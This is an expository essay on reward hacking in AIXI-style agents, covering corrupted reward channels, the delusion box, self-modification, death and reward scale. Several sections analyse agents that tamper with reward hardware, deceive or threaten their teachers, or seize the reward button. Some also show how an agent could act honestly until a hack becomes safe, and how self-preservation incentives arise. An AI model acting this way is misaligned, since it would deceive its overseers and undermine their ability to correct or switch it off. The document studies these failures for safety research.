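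This matters more when the scoring takes more judgement. A referee who only confirms that a chess game ended in checkmate applies a rule that a program could also apply, and another person can easily check the result. A judge of stories has no such rule. Marking the stories later, or without knowing who wrote them, removes some ways of influencing the judge, but the judge still has to read the story, and the story itself can still influence the score.

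### Why the agent can't tell from its rewards

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can't learn from the reward signal alone which states have corrupt rewards, and so can't learn to avoid them, unless it knows something in advance about the corruption. They measured performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start.

Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes a cake. At least two worlds fit these observations, so the robot cannot tell from them which world it is in.

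| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking a cake | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Showering corrupts the reward in world A, and baking corrupts it in world B. Over 100 cycles, a robot that always showers has a regret of 80 in world A and 0 in world B. A robot that always bakes has a regret of 0 in world A and 80 in world B. A robot that divides its time equally has a regret of 40 in both worlds, and no strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

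World B is the mirror image of world A. Each true reward *x* becomes 1 − *x*, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. If the agent has to allow for every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, every environment has such a mirror image. The agent receives the same percepts in both, so it behaves the same way in both.

The general proof follows from this. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest total true reward that any policy can get in an environment, and let *G* be the total that the agent gets. Its regret there is *M* − *G*. In the mirror-image environment, where high and low are swapped, its regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is half of that or more. Applying this to the environment with the widest gap between *M* and *m* shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least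 half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues call the result a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar theorems about optimisation.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes its theorem as unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one and no agent could learn from it. The theorem is useful because it shows that designers must state how they think the two rewards are related. In both the shower and boat race examples, the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero, which violates the tempting assumption that the two never differ by more than a small amount.

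For AIXI, the theorem means that no sequence of rewards can prove an environment unhackable. Even after an agent has won a million games of tic-tac-toe, its history is consistent with a world in which its designers wanted it to lose. AIXI's preference for short programs could decide between the two explanations, most likely in favour of an uncorrupted reward, since corruption takes extra code to describe. That guess is right for tic-tac-toe but wrong for a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Confirming that the reward can't be manipulated therefore requires people who can inspect the program and who know what they wanted from it.

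Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a limited number of states, *q*, are corrupt, that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay there, and that states with a high true reward are common. They tested two agents that learn by updating probabilities. One maximised observed reward, as AIXI does. The other maximised expected true reward and used the observed reward only as evidence about it.

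Both agents can still fail almost completely. In the worst case, with *n* states that might be corrupt, each has a long-run regret of 1 − 1/*n* per cycle, which is 0.99 when *n* is 100. The agent that maximises observed reward goes to the state with the highest reading, and that state may be corrupt. The other agent does not seek corrupt reward, but it still fails because it has to settle on whichever state its evidence favours and cannot check whether the evidence from that state is sound.

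### What richer data and less optimisation can do

An agent can check a state's reward if it can learn about that reward from a different state. If its reward sensor is faulty in the shower, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent sees the reward for showering only through the faulty sensor. If it could ask a person about showering while it stood in the kitchen, the fault would not affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning.

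"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state that the designers know to be free of corruption, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the maximum number of corrupt states. If one state is corrupt, three are enough, because at most one report can be wrong and the other two outvote it. If two are corrupt, it takes five.

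Some sources of data meet these conditions better than others. A supervisor in the laboratory can carefully evaluate situations that occur elsewhere. Stories can describe almost any situation and can reach the agent in many places. Watching a person act is less useful because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states, and the agent may misperceive those choices where it most needs to see them accurately. Everitt and colleagues concluded that evaluations and stories, unlike ordinary rewards, can overcome faulty sensors under reasonably realistic assumptions. They recommended combining several sources.

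The guarantee covers only errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. If the supervisor has a mistaken view of showering, the agent will hear the same mistake in every room, and taking a majority vote will not correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that handling such errors probably requires different assumptions.

Richer data also wouldn't be enough for AIXI as Hutter defined it, because the designers would have to change what the agent maximises too. AIXI tries to maximise the number on its reward channel, whereas the agent that Everitt and colleagues proved successful tries to maximise true reward and uses the reports to infer it. If everyone in the house told AIXI that the shower was worthless, it would use their reports to improve its predictions, correctly predict a reward of 1 in the shower, and go there.

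When such data are unavailable, the agent can optimise less hard. Everitt and colleagues studied quantilisation, an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor's. In its simplest form, a quantilising agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If the list contains many good states and few corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the same simplifying assumptions that left the other agents with almost the maximum regret, and with the best threshold, its long-run regret per cycle is at most

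$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

where |*S*| is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06. In a keynote transcribed in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, Hutter describes a related use of randomness as a way of "avoiding over-optimization".

Everitt and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million cycles each time. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 0.92 in observed reward but less than 0.01 in true reward, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilising agent had almost the same observed reward, but its true reward averaged 0.77. With only one goal tile, its true reward averaged just 0.05, and lowering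 its threshold raised this to 0.38. Its results also varied widely between runs, since it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed there.

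## Embodied agents whose reward channel is part of the world

An embodied agent acts in the same physical world that contains its reward channel. One example is Hutter's humanoid robot, which is modelled on Honda's ASIMO and has an AIXI brain. It gets its reward partly from its battery and body and partly from its teachers. Hutter asked what would happen if somebody released this robot into society, and he warned that researchers should rigorously study some of the questions this raises before taking the risk.

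A move in tic-tac-toe can change only the board. A robot's arm can move anything within reach, including the parts that produce its reward.

### From the battery to the agent's input

The battery reward starts with the charge in the battery. A gauge measures the charge, and a wire carries the reading to a computer, where a program combines it with the other parts of the reward. The program writes the total into memory, and the agent reads its reward from there. The robot is meant to raise this reward by plugging in the charger, but it could also jam the gauge, feed a false signal into the wire, edit the program or write a higher number into the memory.

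The teachers' part of the reward starts with something the robot does, such as clearing a table. A teacher looks at the table, judges the work and presses a button, which sends a signal to the same program. The robot could hide the dirty dishes in a cupboard so that the table only looks cleared. It could also persuade the teacher to think better of the work, take the button away, or imitate the button's signal.

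These hacks bring different amounts of reward. Suppose the battery counts for 0.3 of the reward, the body for 0.2 and the teacher for 0.5. On an ordinary day the battery scores 0.8, the body 0.9 and the robot's work 0.6.

| What the robot alters | Battery part | Body part | Teacher part | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| The battery gauge | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
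| The teacher's marks | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| The total in memory | no effect | no effect | no effect | 1.00 |

A hack near the start of the chain raises only one part of the reward, while changing the total overrides every earlier step. But jamming a gauge or flattering a teacher doesn't require access to the computer. AIXI would weigh each hack's chance of working against the reward it would bring.

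Everitt and Hutter see no reason in principle why an advanced learning system couldn't find such hacks, though whether a real robot could is an empirical question. People can see how editing a reward program would raise the reward, so a system designed to maximise reward could work it out too. One of their hypothetical agents gets wireless updates from its manufacturer, and a connection like that might let a robot reach its reward program without opening its casing.

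In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter split the chain that produces the reward at the point where the judge decides on one, and they call this decision the inner reward. A "self-delusion function" then turns the inner reward into the reward the agent observes. If a chess-playing agent has altered its sensor to report 1 every time, the function returns 1 whatever the judge decides. An agent that deceives the judge changes the inner reward instead and leaves the function alone, so securing everything between the judge and the agent does not prevent this deception.

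### Teachers as a route to reward

A robot controlled by AIXI would need teachers at first because it would start with almost no knowledge of the world. Hutter points out that it might work perfectly until its battery was nearly empty and then stop, too late to learn about recharging. He expects AIXI to learn even from crude teachers, as long as their rewards tend to favor the right behavior. He also expects it to learn to listen to a teacher, because instruction is faster than trial and error.

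AIXI would try to please its programmers only while that was the best way to get reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which examines the problems of agents that are part of their own environment, describes a case in which programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like. They hope AIXI will use its intelligence to work out what they want, but it would instead try to get control of the button, because that brings more reward than pleasing them.

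Hutter had written in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their teachers. He considered this a general social problem that successful AI will cause, with "nothing specifically to do with AIXI", because any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them. He thought AIXI might hack its reward hardware directly where there are no people to manipulate, although he expected it to resist doing so because hacking would be unlikely to help it survive.

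AIXI is not the only agent that could manipulate people, but its motives differ. An employee who could fool the boss may still care about the work or dislike lying, whereas nothing in AIXI's formula could outweigh a gain in reward. AIXI could also hack hardware when people are present. For example, a robot with both a teacher and a gauge could deceive the teacher and jam the gauge.

A robot with a loudspeaker can manipulate its teacher. Locks and encryption protect the reward button and its signal, but the teacher has to watch and hear the robot to judge it, so the robot can influence the teacher through what it shows and says. Unlike a gauge, a teacher can notice a hack and respond. A teacher who sees through a lie or resents a threat may give a low reward or switch the robot off.

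Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per cycle from the teacher, a successful deception earns 1, and a discovered deception earns 0 from then on. Deception has a higher expected reward than honest work only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. A clumsy robot with a 50 percent chance would stay honest, while a persuasive one with a 90 percent chance would deceive the teacher. Owners who had watched the clumsy robot behave well for years would learn little about how the persuasive one would behave.

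*Embedded Agency* considers moving the button inside the agent, as a sealed box that issues rewards and punishes any attempt to modify it. The punishment deters an agent that expects to fail, but not one that expects to succeed quickly, because the box would stop punishing it once modified.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, formalized the part of the chain nearest the agent. They divide everything outside the agent into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which in the robot's case includes the battery, the gauge and the teachers. It produces a percept, which the delusion box can rewrite before the agent receives it.

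The agent chooses the rewriting rule. In each cycle *t*, its action consists of a program *d*ₜ for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The percept that reaches the agent is

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $o^e_t$ is the percept from the inner environment and both percepts include the reward. At the start, the box runs a program that changes nothing. The inner environment can't access the box's program.

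For the robot, the box could be a chip on the last stretch of wire. It is more powerful than a jammed gauge because the agent can give it any rewriting rule. To manipulate a teacher, the robot uses its ordinary actions rather than the box, and the teacher's reward then passes through the box as a genuine percept from the inner environment.

The agent doesn't know in advance that there is a box or that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored its environment and now assigns the box's existence a high enough probability for their argument to hold. This is a strong assumption for AIXI, which explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward.

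They then compare four agents. All of them plan in the same way as AIXI, but they count different things.

| Agent | What it counts | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward received | Sets every reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its percepts, as early as possible | Produces the shortest series of percepts that satisfies the goal |
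| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses its history has ruled out by a fixed future cycle | Mostly leaves its percepts alone |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent whose starting weights are the universal prior. Hibbard (2011) observes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument about this agent does not depend on that prior. The argument therefore also covers reward maximisers that start with different beliefs.

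### Why three of the agents use the box

Let *P* be the probability that the reward-seeking agent gives to the box's existence, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If it programs the box to output a reward of 1, it expects at least *P* per cycle. If it ignores the box, it expects at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), because honest work in a world without a box can't earn more than 1. Comparing the two shows that the agent will use the box at the latest when

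$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is about 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 0.83 if it earns 0.8. If honest work always earns 1, the threshold is also 1, so the argument gives the agent no reason to use the box.

Real thresholds could be far lower, because the inequality allows for the agent getting no reward at all if it tries the box and finds none. In practice, it could notice the failure and go back to work. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per cycle whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt loses one cycle's reward. An agent with a horizon of 100 cycles should then try the box if *P* exceeds about 0.04.

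The goal-seeking agent's goal loses half its value with each cycle of delay. Suppose a robot needs ten cycles to tidy a room, but three cycles of false camera images would satisfy its goal. Tidying the room is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and the false images are worth at least *P* × 2⁻³, so the robot will use the box once *P* exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 percent. If the false images took as long as the tidying, the box would offer no advantage. Although this agent doesn't depend on a reward signal, it can still deceive itself because it judges success by its percepts.

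A prediction-seeking agent has to make mistakes to learn, and the number is roughly the negative base-2 logarithm of the prior weight of what it has to learn. It may therefore make about 1,000 wrong predictions before it learns an environment with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It makes fewer mistakes learning only that some delusion box exists, because the environments with a box have a greater combined weight than any one of them. Once the agent believes a box exists, it can program the box to print zeros forever and predict every one correctly.

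Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to drug use, except that this agent can still reason clearly about the world. It needs to replace only the reward number, so it can leave the camera image untouched. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent has little use for it

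The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its starting weights. Few hypotheses predict an improbable history, so observing one rules out many hypotheses.

Suppose eight equally likely hypotheses are left, and each predicts a different series of three bits from the inner environment. If the agent leaves its percepts alone, the three bits eliminate seven hypotheses. If it programs the box to print 111, all eight hypotheses predict 111 and none is eliminated, because the program's output is the same in every world that contains a box.

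Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent won't use the box consistently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that their argument also requires that the agent cannot predict the inner environment and that the box cannot produce all percepts at random with equal probability. A box that could generate random noise might be very attractive to an agent that looks for improbable percepts.

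In the *AIXIjs* simulations, two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent that pursued unpredictable percepts got stuck at a source of noise and stopped exploring. A third kind, which sought percepts it expected to change its beliefs, explored normally because noise teaches it nothing.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it was the only one that behaved as designed. But its design doesn't include any task people might want done. Such a robot would have no reason to clear a table unless it expected to learn something by doing so. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent's aims are very specialised.

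None of these results about the four agents is a full theorem. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and support them with "arguments", and Hibbard agrees that the arguments, though they look formal, are not complete proofs. The inequality for the reward-seeking agent follows from its assumptions by simple algebra. The weakest assumption is that the agent will come to believe in the box strongly enough. The argument for the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning version to behave similarly but do not prove it.

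### When the environment can change the agent's code

So far the agents lose nothing by using the box, because nothing can damage them. When Hutter wrote in 2012 that his robot would probably not hack its reward system, he had the possibility of death in mind. He cited Ring and Orseau's paper, which considers that possibility in its second half.

Ring and Orseau place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer runs whatever code is there. Each action now has a third part, in which the agent proposes its own next code. An agent can therefore die, in the sense that its code is replaced with code that no longer pursues the same aim.

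For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 in every cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 in every other cycle. They then argue that the best possible reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent, under two conditions:

- The code can take only two forms. It is either the original or a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and makes the box output a reward of 0.
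- The box can falsify the reward without hiding anything. The agent still sees everything that the inner environment reports, including the true reward.

As long as its code is intact, the reward-seeking agent uses the box to collect a reward of 1 in every cycle. Once the simpleton replaces the agent, the reward is 0 in every cycle. The agent's total reward is therefore the number of cycles its code stays intact, which is also the survival agent's score, so both agents rank all plans in the same order. For example, both assign a value of 60 to a plan that keeps the code intact for 60 of the next 100 cycles.

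Once the robot's reward stood at 1 regardless of the battery gauge, a high reading would no longer matter. But a flat battery would still stop the program, so the robot would have a reason to recharge properly. It would not need its teachers' approval, but they could still endanger it by erasing its code or help it by making repairs. Clearing tables would matter only if it helped the robot stay in operation.

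This argument depends on the condition that only two codes are possible. Suppose there were a third version of the code that differed from the original but also set the reward to 1. A reward-seeking agent would lose nothing if this version replaced the original, because it values its code only as a means of keeping the reward high. The survival agent would score 0 from then on. Ring and Orseau's argument also covers only agents that already know their environment, though they think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

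It is less clear that the result applies to AIXI itself, which assumes that nothing can overwrite its policy. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways in which an agent can predict the results of its choices. A "self-corruption aware" prediction includes later changes to the agent's own policy, while an unaware one assumes that the agent will keep following its present policy. If the robot considered unplugging its own processor, an aware prediction would show that it could no longer choose anything, while an unaware one would show it acting as cleverly as before. AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will choose its later actions too, so it resembles the unaware kind, although AIXI could still learn from experience that some events lead to low reward.

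Caution can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one cycle whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the environment later became harmless.

The other agents face harder choices when they can die. A goal-seeking agent that watches false percepts can't see danger coming, so it might find a safe state before using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could do this by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Or it might pursue its goal in the inner environment. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to protect itself, but it makes prediction errors when it does. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to stay intact so that it can keep choosing well, but it doesn't become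 a survival agent, because keeping its code intact doesn't by itself teach it anything new.

An agent's memory is also part of the physical world. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) examined agents whose memories the environment can alter, and showed that only truly random behaviour is optimal in certain environments. AIXI's formula, in contrast, relies on a perfect record of every action and percept.

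The same two researchers went further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its computation time and space. In the most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Their criticism seems fair for reward hacking, since without a fixed boundary around the agent it is hard even to define which signal is its reward.

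### Simulated agents with a built-in hack

The experiments on these ideas use simplified agents in small simulated worlds. Majha and colleagues adapted their grids from a demonstration in *AIXIjs*, where stepping on the blue tile also set every later reward to about 10¹⁶.

The agent planned six cycles ahead. At first it explored the grid and looked for the dispenser as usual. As soon as the blue tile came within its planning range, it gave up the search and went straight to it. Afterwards every action brought the same enormous reward, so it had no reason to prefer one action to another and did nothing useful.

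This shows what reward tampering looks like, but it is weak evidence about AIXI because, as in the later experiments, the programmer supplied the hack. The agent headed for the tile before it had stepped on it, which suggests that its model of the grid already included the tile's effect. So it didn't have to discover that its sensors could be altered, or how to alter them.

The size of the reward also made the choice easy. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 10¹⁶ once would have an expected value of ten million. In Ring and Orseau's model the reward can't exceed 1, so an agent that already earns 0.8 per cycle without the box gains only 0.2 per cycle by using it. A more informative experiment would use a hack with a modest gain and a real downside, and would let the agent find the hack itself.

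Majha and colleagues extend the demonstration to ask which of its own parts an agent has reason to alter. They start with an agent that can't reach any of its parts and then give it access to some of them, which they call partial embedding. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent can gain by altering the reward number or the reward function, but not by falsifying its observations. If a program calculates the reward from the agent's observations, as it would in most robots, the agent can also gain by falsifying them.

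The agent's use of all four kinds of blue tile matched these predictions. Majha and colleagues don't report how often agents with less planning power missed the tile, so the experiments don't show how much planning a hack of a given difficulty requires.

Majha and colleagues also describe, but do not test, an agent that receives reward for what it believes. Suppose a cleaning robot gets more reward the tidier it believes the room to be. Closing its eyes wouldn't help, because failing to see dirt is no evidence that the dirt has gone. But if the belief is stored in memory, the robot could edit it. It could also rewrite the routine that updates its beliefs, so that anything it saw would count as evidence of a tidy room. They are unsure whether an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to do this. It probably would if it counted rewards for its future beliefs, but not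 if it used its present beliefs to judge the future state of the room.

Majha and colleagues propose a definition of vulnerability to wireheading, their word for this kind of tampering. Roughly, an agent is vulnerable if it behaves differently once it has access to its own parts. They concede that this definition may include some welcome behaviour, such as an agent correcting its designers' mistake. A robot that wiped dirt off its own camera lens would behave differently from one that couldn't reach the lens, but it would see the room more accurately.

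## Whether long-term expected reward would deter hacking

A robot that can reach its own reward channel won't necessarily interfere with it. AIXI compares plans by the total reward it expects, so it would reject a hack that raised its reward for a while but led to its early destruction. Hutter has twice used this reasoning to argue that AIXI would probably leave its reward signal alone.

### Hutter's argument

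In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter argues that AIXI will probably resist hacking its reward hardware, because doing so is "unlikely to increase its long-term survival". He has in mind robots that are rewarded for things that keep them running, such as having a full battery. He compares AIXI with most people, who avoid hard drugs because of the catastrophic long-term consequences.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter asks whether his AIXI robot would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He answers "Likely no", because death would make its long-term reward small. He adds that the answers to many of his questions about AIXI probably depend on its upbringing.

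The earlier version leaves a gap. AIXI maximises reward, not survival, so a hack that raised its reward and left its lifespan unchanged would be a gain. The later version fills the gap by claiming that hacking leads to death. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Hacking the reward shortens the agent's life.
2. Death ends the reward.
3. AIXI foresees both of these things.
4. The reward lost through an early death is greater than the extra reward collected before it.

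If all four premises are true, AIXI won't hack its reward signal. Hutter makes the argument in a short remark and gives no numbers, but whether the last premise is true depends entirely on them.

### When a risky hack breaks even

Suppose honest work earns a robot 0.6 per cycle and carries no risk. Over 1,000 cycles it earns 600. A hack would raise the reward to 1 per cycle, but with a constant chance *d* of dying in each cycle, after which the reward is 0. The expected total from hacking is

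$$(1-d)+(1-d)^2+\cdots+(1-d)^{1000}$$

| Chance of death per cycle | Chance of surviving all 1,000 cycles | Expected total from hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 952 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 632 |
| 0.002 | 14% | 432 |
| 0.01 | almost none | 99 |

AIXI would be indifferent between the hack and honest work when *d* is about 0.0011, even though the robot then has only a one-in-three chance of surviving to the end. So a hack has to be quite dangerous before the danger deters AIXI.

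Honest work also carries risks, which make hacking relatively more attractive. If the honest robot had a 0.0005 chance of dying in each cycle, its expected total would fall to 472, and AIXI would accept a hack with a risk of up to about 0.0017 per cycle.

These figures are for a robot that either works honestly or hacks and lets itself decay. The robot could instead hack for 90 percent of its cycles and spend the rest maintaining itself, earning the honest rate of 0.6. If it survives, it earns 900 + 60 = 960. That plan would beat honest work even if it had a 37 percent chance of destroying the robot at the start.

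This refutes the premise that hacking shortens life, at least as a general claim. An agent that does nothing but hack will die, but AIXI can plan to avoid this. Hutter points out in the same passage that a robot that maximises reward will maintain itself, because a malfunction would lower its reward. This incentive is stronger after a hack, because the hacking robot loses 1 unit of reward per cycle when its battery is flat, while the honest robot loses 0.6.

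Counting maintenance at only 0.6 also favors Hutter's position, because a robot that has overwritten its reward number would keep receiving 1 while it charged its battery, for a total of 1,000. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, in the paper Hutter cites alongside his "Likely no", also combines hacking with self-preservation.

Maintenance can't remove every danger. The robot might damage its processor while tampering with it, or its owners might notice and switch it off. Whether these dangers are large enough to deter AIXI depends on the robot and its owners. If the only danger is in the act of tampering, AIXI will accept up to a 40 percent chance of destroying itself, because a 60 percent chance of earning 1,000 is worth the same as the 600 it could earn without tampering.

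### The comparison with drugs

Hard drugs impair judgement, which a falsified reward signal need not do. A drug user may neglect food or take foolish risks, but a robot that overwrites only its reward number still has an accurate camera image and can plan its next recharge as well as before. Hutter's argument fits the rats in Olds and Milner's experiment better than it fits AIXI, because AIXI would predict hunger and plan to eat.

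Drugs also cause tolerance, so the same dose gives less and less pleasure. Nothing in AIXI's definition makes a reward wear off like this. Without discounting, a reward of 1 counts as much in the 900th cycle as in the first. If a hack's reward did wear off, starting at 1 and falling by 0.001 each cycle, the hack would earn about 500 over 1,000 cycles. AIXI would then choose honest work that earned more than that, even if the hack were perfectly safe.

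People also refuse drugs for reasons that AIXI does not have. A parent might refuse a safe, permanently pleasant drug to go on caring for a child.

The analogy works best for a hack that destroys information the robot needs. If the robot can only tell its charge from the battery gauge, jamming the gauge at full would hide that the battery was running out, much as a painkiller can hide an injury. AIXI would then have a reason to leave the gauge alone, although it could also jam the gauge and recharge on a fixed schedule. It would have no such reason to avoid changing the reward number further along the wire.

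### How the horizon changes the answer

The expected total reward from a hack with a constant risk of death is bounded. If the risk is 0.001 per cycle, the total stays below 1,000 however long the horizon, while the total from safe, honest work keeps rising.

| Horizon in cycles | Total from honest work | Expected total from a hack with a 0.001 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 632 |
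| 2,000 | 1,200 | 864 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 999 |

AIXI prefers the hack if its horizon is shorter than about 1,120 cycles, and honest work if it is longer. Discounting has a similar effect, and with a discount factor γ of 0.99, AIXI would accept a risk of up to about 0.0067 per cycle. So Hutter's argument is strongest for far-sighted agents.

A very short horizon can also prevent hacking when the hack takes time to prepare. If this hack took five unrewarded cycles to set up, an agent with a horizon of 12 cycles would not attempt it. An agent with a horizon of 100 cycles would hack, and one with a horizon of 2,000 would not, because the hack would be too dangerous.

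Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age. He remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. An agent that planned this way would accept the hack at 500 cycles old and refuse it at 2,000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter favours a discount under which the horizon grows faster than any computable function. He is unsure whether the choice of horizon matters much, provided it is long enough.

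But a long horizon also gives the agent time to make the hack safer. Suppose AIXI has 10,000 cycles and expects that 1,000 cycles of honest work will teach it enough to hack without risk. If it waits and then hacks, it would earn 600 from the honest work and 9,000 from the hack, for a total of 9,600, compared with 6,000 from honest work alone. The danger of hacking would only delay the hack, and during the first 1,000 cycles observers would see the restraint that Hutter predicts.

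AIXI would also accept less risk from hacking if honest work earned more. Over 1,000 cycles, it would accept a risk of about 0.0011 per cycle if honest work earned 0.6, about 0.0002 if it earned 0.9 and about 0.00002 if it earned 0.99. If honest work were certain to earn the maximum in every cycle, any extra risk would deter a hack. That certainty is unlikely, since the robot's battery runs down whenever it works, and its teachers might become stricter or go away. If AIXI doubts that the maximum will continue, a hack that secured it would raise the expected total reward.

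### Death as missing probability

The calculations so far have treated death as a reward of 0 from then on. AIXI's formula has no explicit term for death, but some of the programs it considers stop producing percepts after a while, which is a natural way to represent it. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever finish (the halting problem). AIXI therefore has to keep them, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1.

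*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the amount by which AIXI's percept probabilities fall short of 1 as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. If AIXI gives a probability of 0.7 to one percept, 0.2 to another and 0 to the rest, the remaining 0.1 is its estimated chance of receiving no percept. AIXI chooses each action in response to the percepts so far, so without a new percept it can't act again.

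They prove that this is equivalent to a more familiar picture of death, in which any environment with missing probability gains a "death" percept. This percept receives the missing probability, has a reward of 0, and repeats forever once it has appeared. Every policy keeps the same expected reward, because each added term is multiplied by 0. So AIXI can act as if death were worth 0 without any explicit idea of death.

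This result uses a revised definition of value, in which rewards received before death still count. In Hutter's one-line formula, a program that stops before the last cycle drops out of the sum, along with any reward it gave earlier. Death would be a stronger deterrent under that formula, and the break-even risk in the 1,000-cycle example would fall from about 0.0011 to about 0.0005.

### Why the reward scale matters

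If an agent can die, adding a constant to every reward can change its choices, as in a game that can end early, because the reward for death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues study an agent that plans like AIXI but already knows its true environment. If rewards can't be negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as another action has some positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses immediate, certain death whenever an action offers it.

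Shifting the scale in the 1,000-cycle example changes how much danger the agent will accept in order to hack.

| Range of rewards | Honest reward | Hacked reward | Break-even chance of death per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.0005 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.4 | 0 | none, as the agent hacks at any risk |

The hack adds 0.4 reward per cycle in every row. On the scale from −1 to 0, honest work gives the agent a total reward of −400 over 1,000 cycles, while the hack gives it 0 whether it lives or dies, so Hutter's argument fails completely. Whether the argument holds depends on the reward scale, which designers might choose for convenience without thinking about death.

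Designers could strengthen the deterrent by shifting the reward scale up, but the agent would then value its life more and have more reason to resist being switched off. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest shifting the scale down instead. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it was capable enough, possibly before it became a threat to people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that it would be hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself. Such an agent would also have a strong motive to hack its reward for as long as it couldn't die.

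AIXI's beliefs about death could matter as much as the scale. In the 2012 list, Hutter says AIXI would probably commit suicide if its upbringing led it to expect the maximum reward forever after death, and probably wouldn't if it expected the minimum. Since AIXI would never have experienced its own death, no observation could directly correct either belief.

### Whether AIXI would foresee its death

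An agent that has to learn about its environment has more trouble estimating the danger than one that already knows the environment. For example, a hack might bring a 0.002 chance of death per cycle in a risky environment and none in a safe one that is otherwise identical. Both environments produce the same percepts while the agent is alive, so each cycle it survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one by 0.998. After 1,000 cycles, that relative weight has fallen to about 14 percent of its initial value. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

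Martin and colleagues prove that, for the actions AIXI actually takes, its estimated chance of dying almost certainly goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk. They say AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal, because if it has always stayed away from a cliff, it may still believe that jumping off would kill it.

This result implies that AIXI could keep expecting harm from a hack it had never tried, as Hutter's argument requires. But once it had tried the hack and survived, that expectation would fade.

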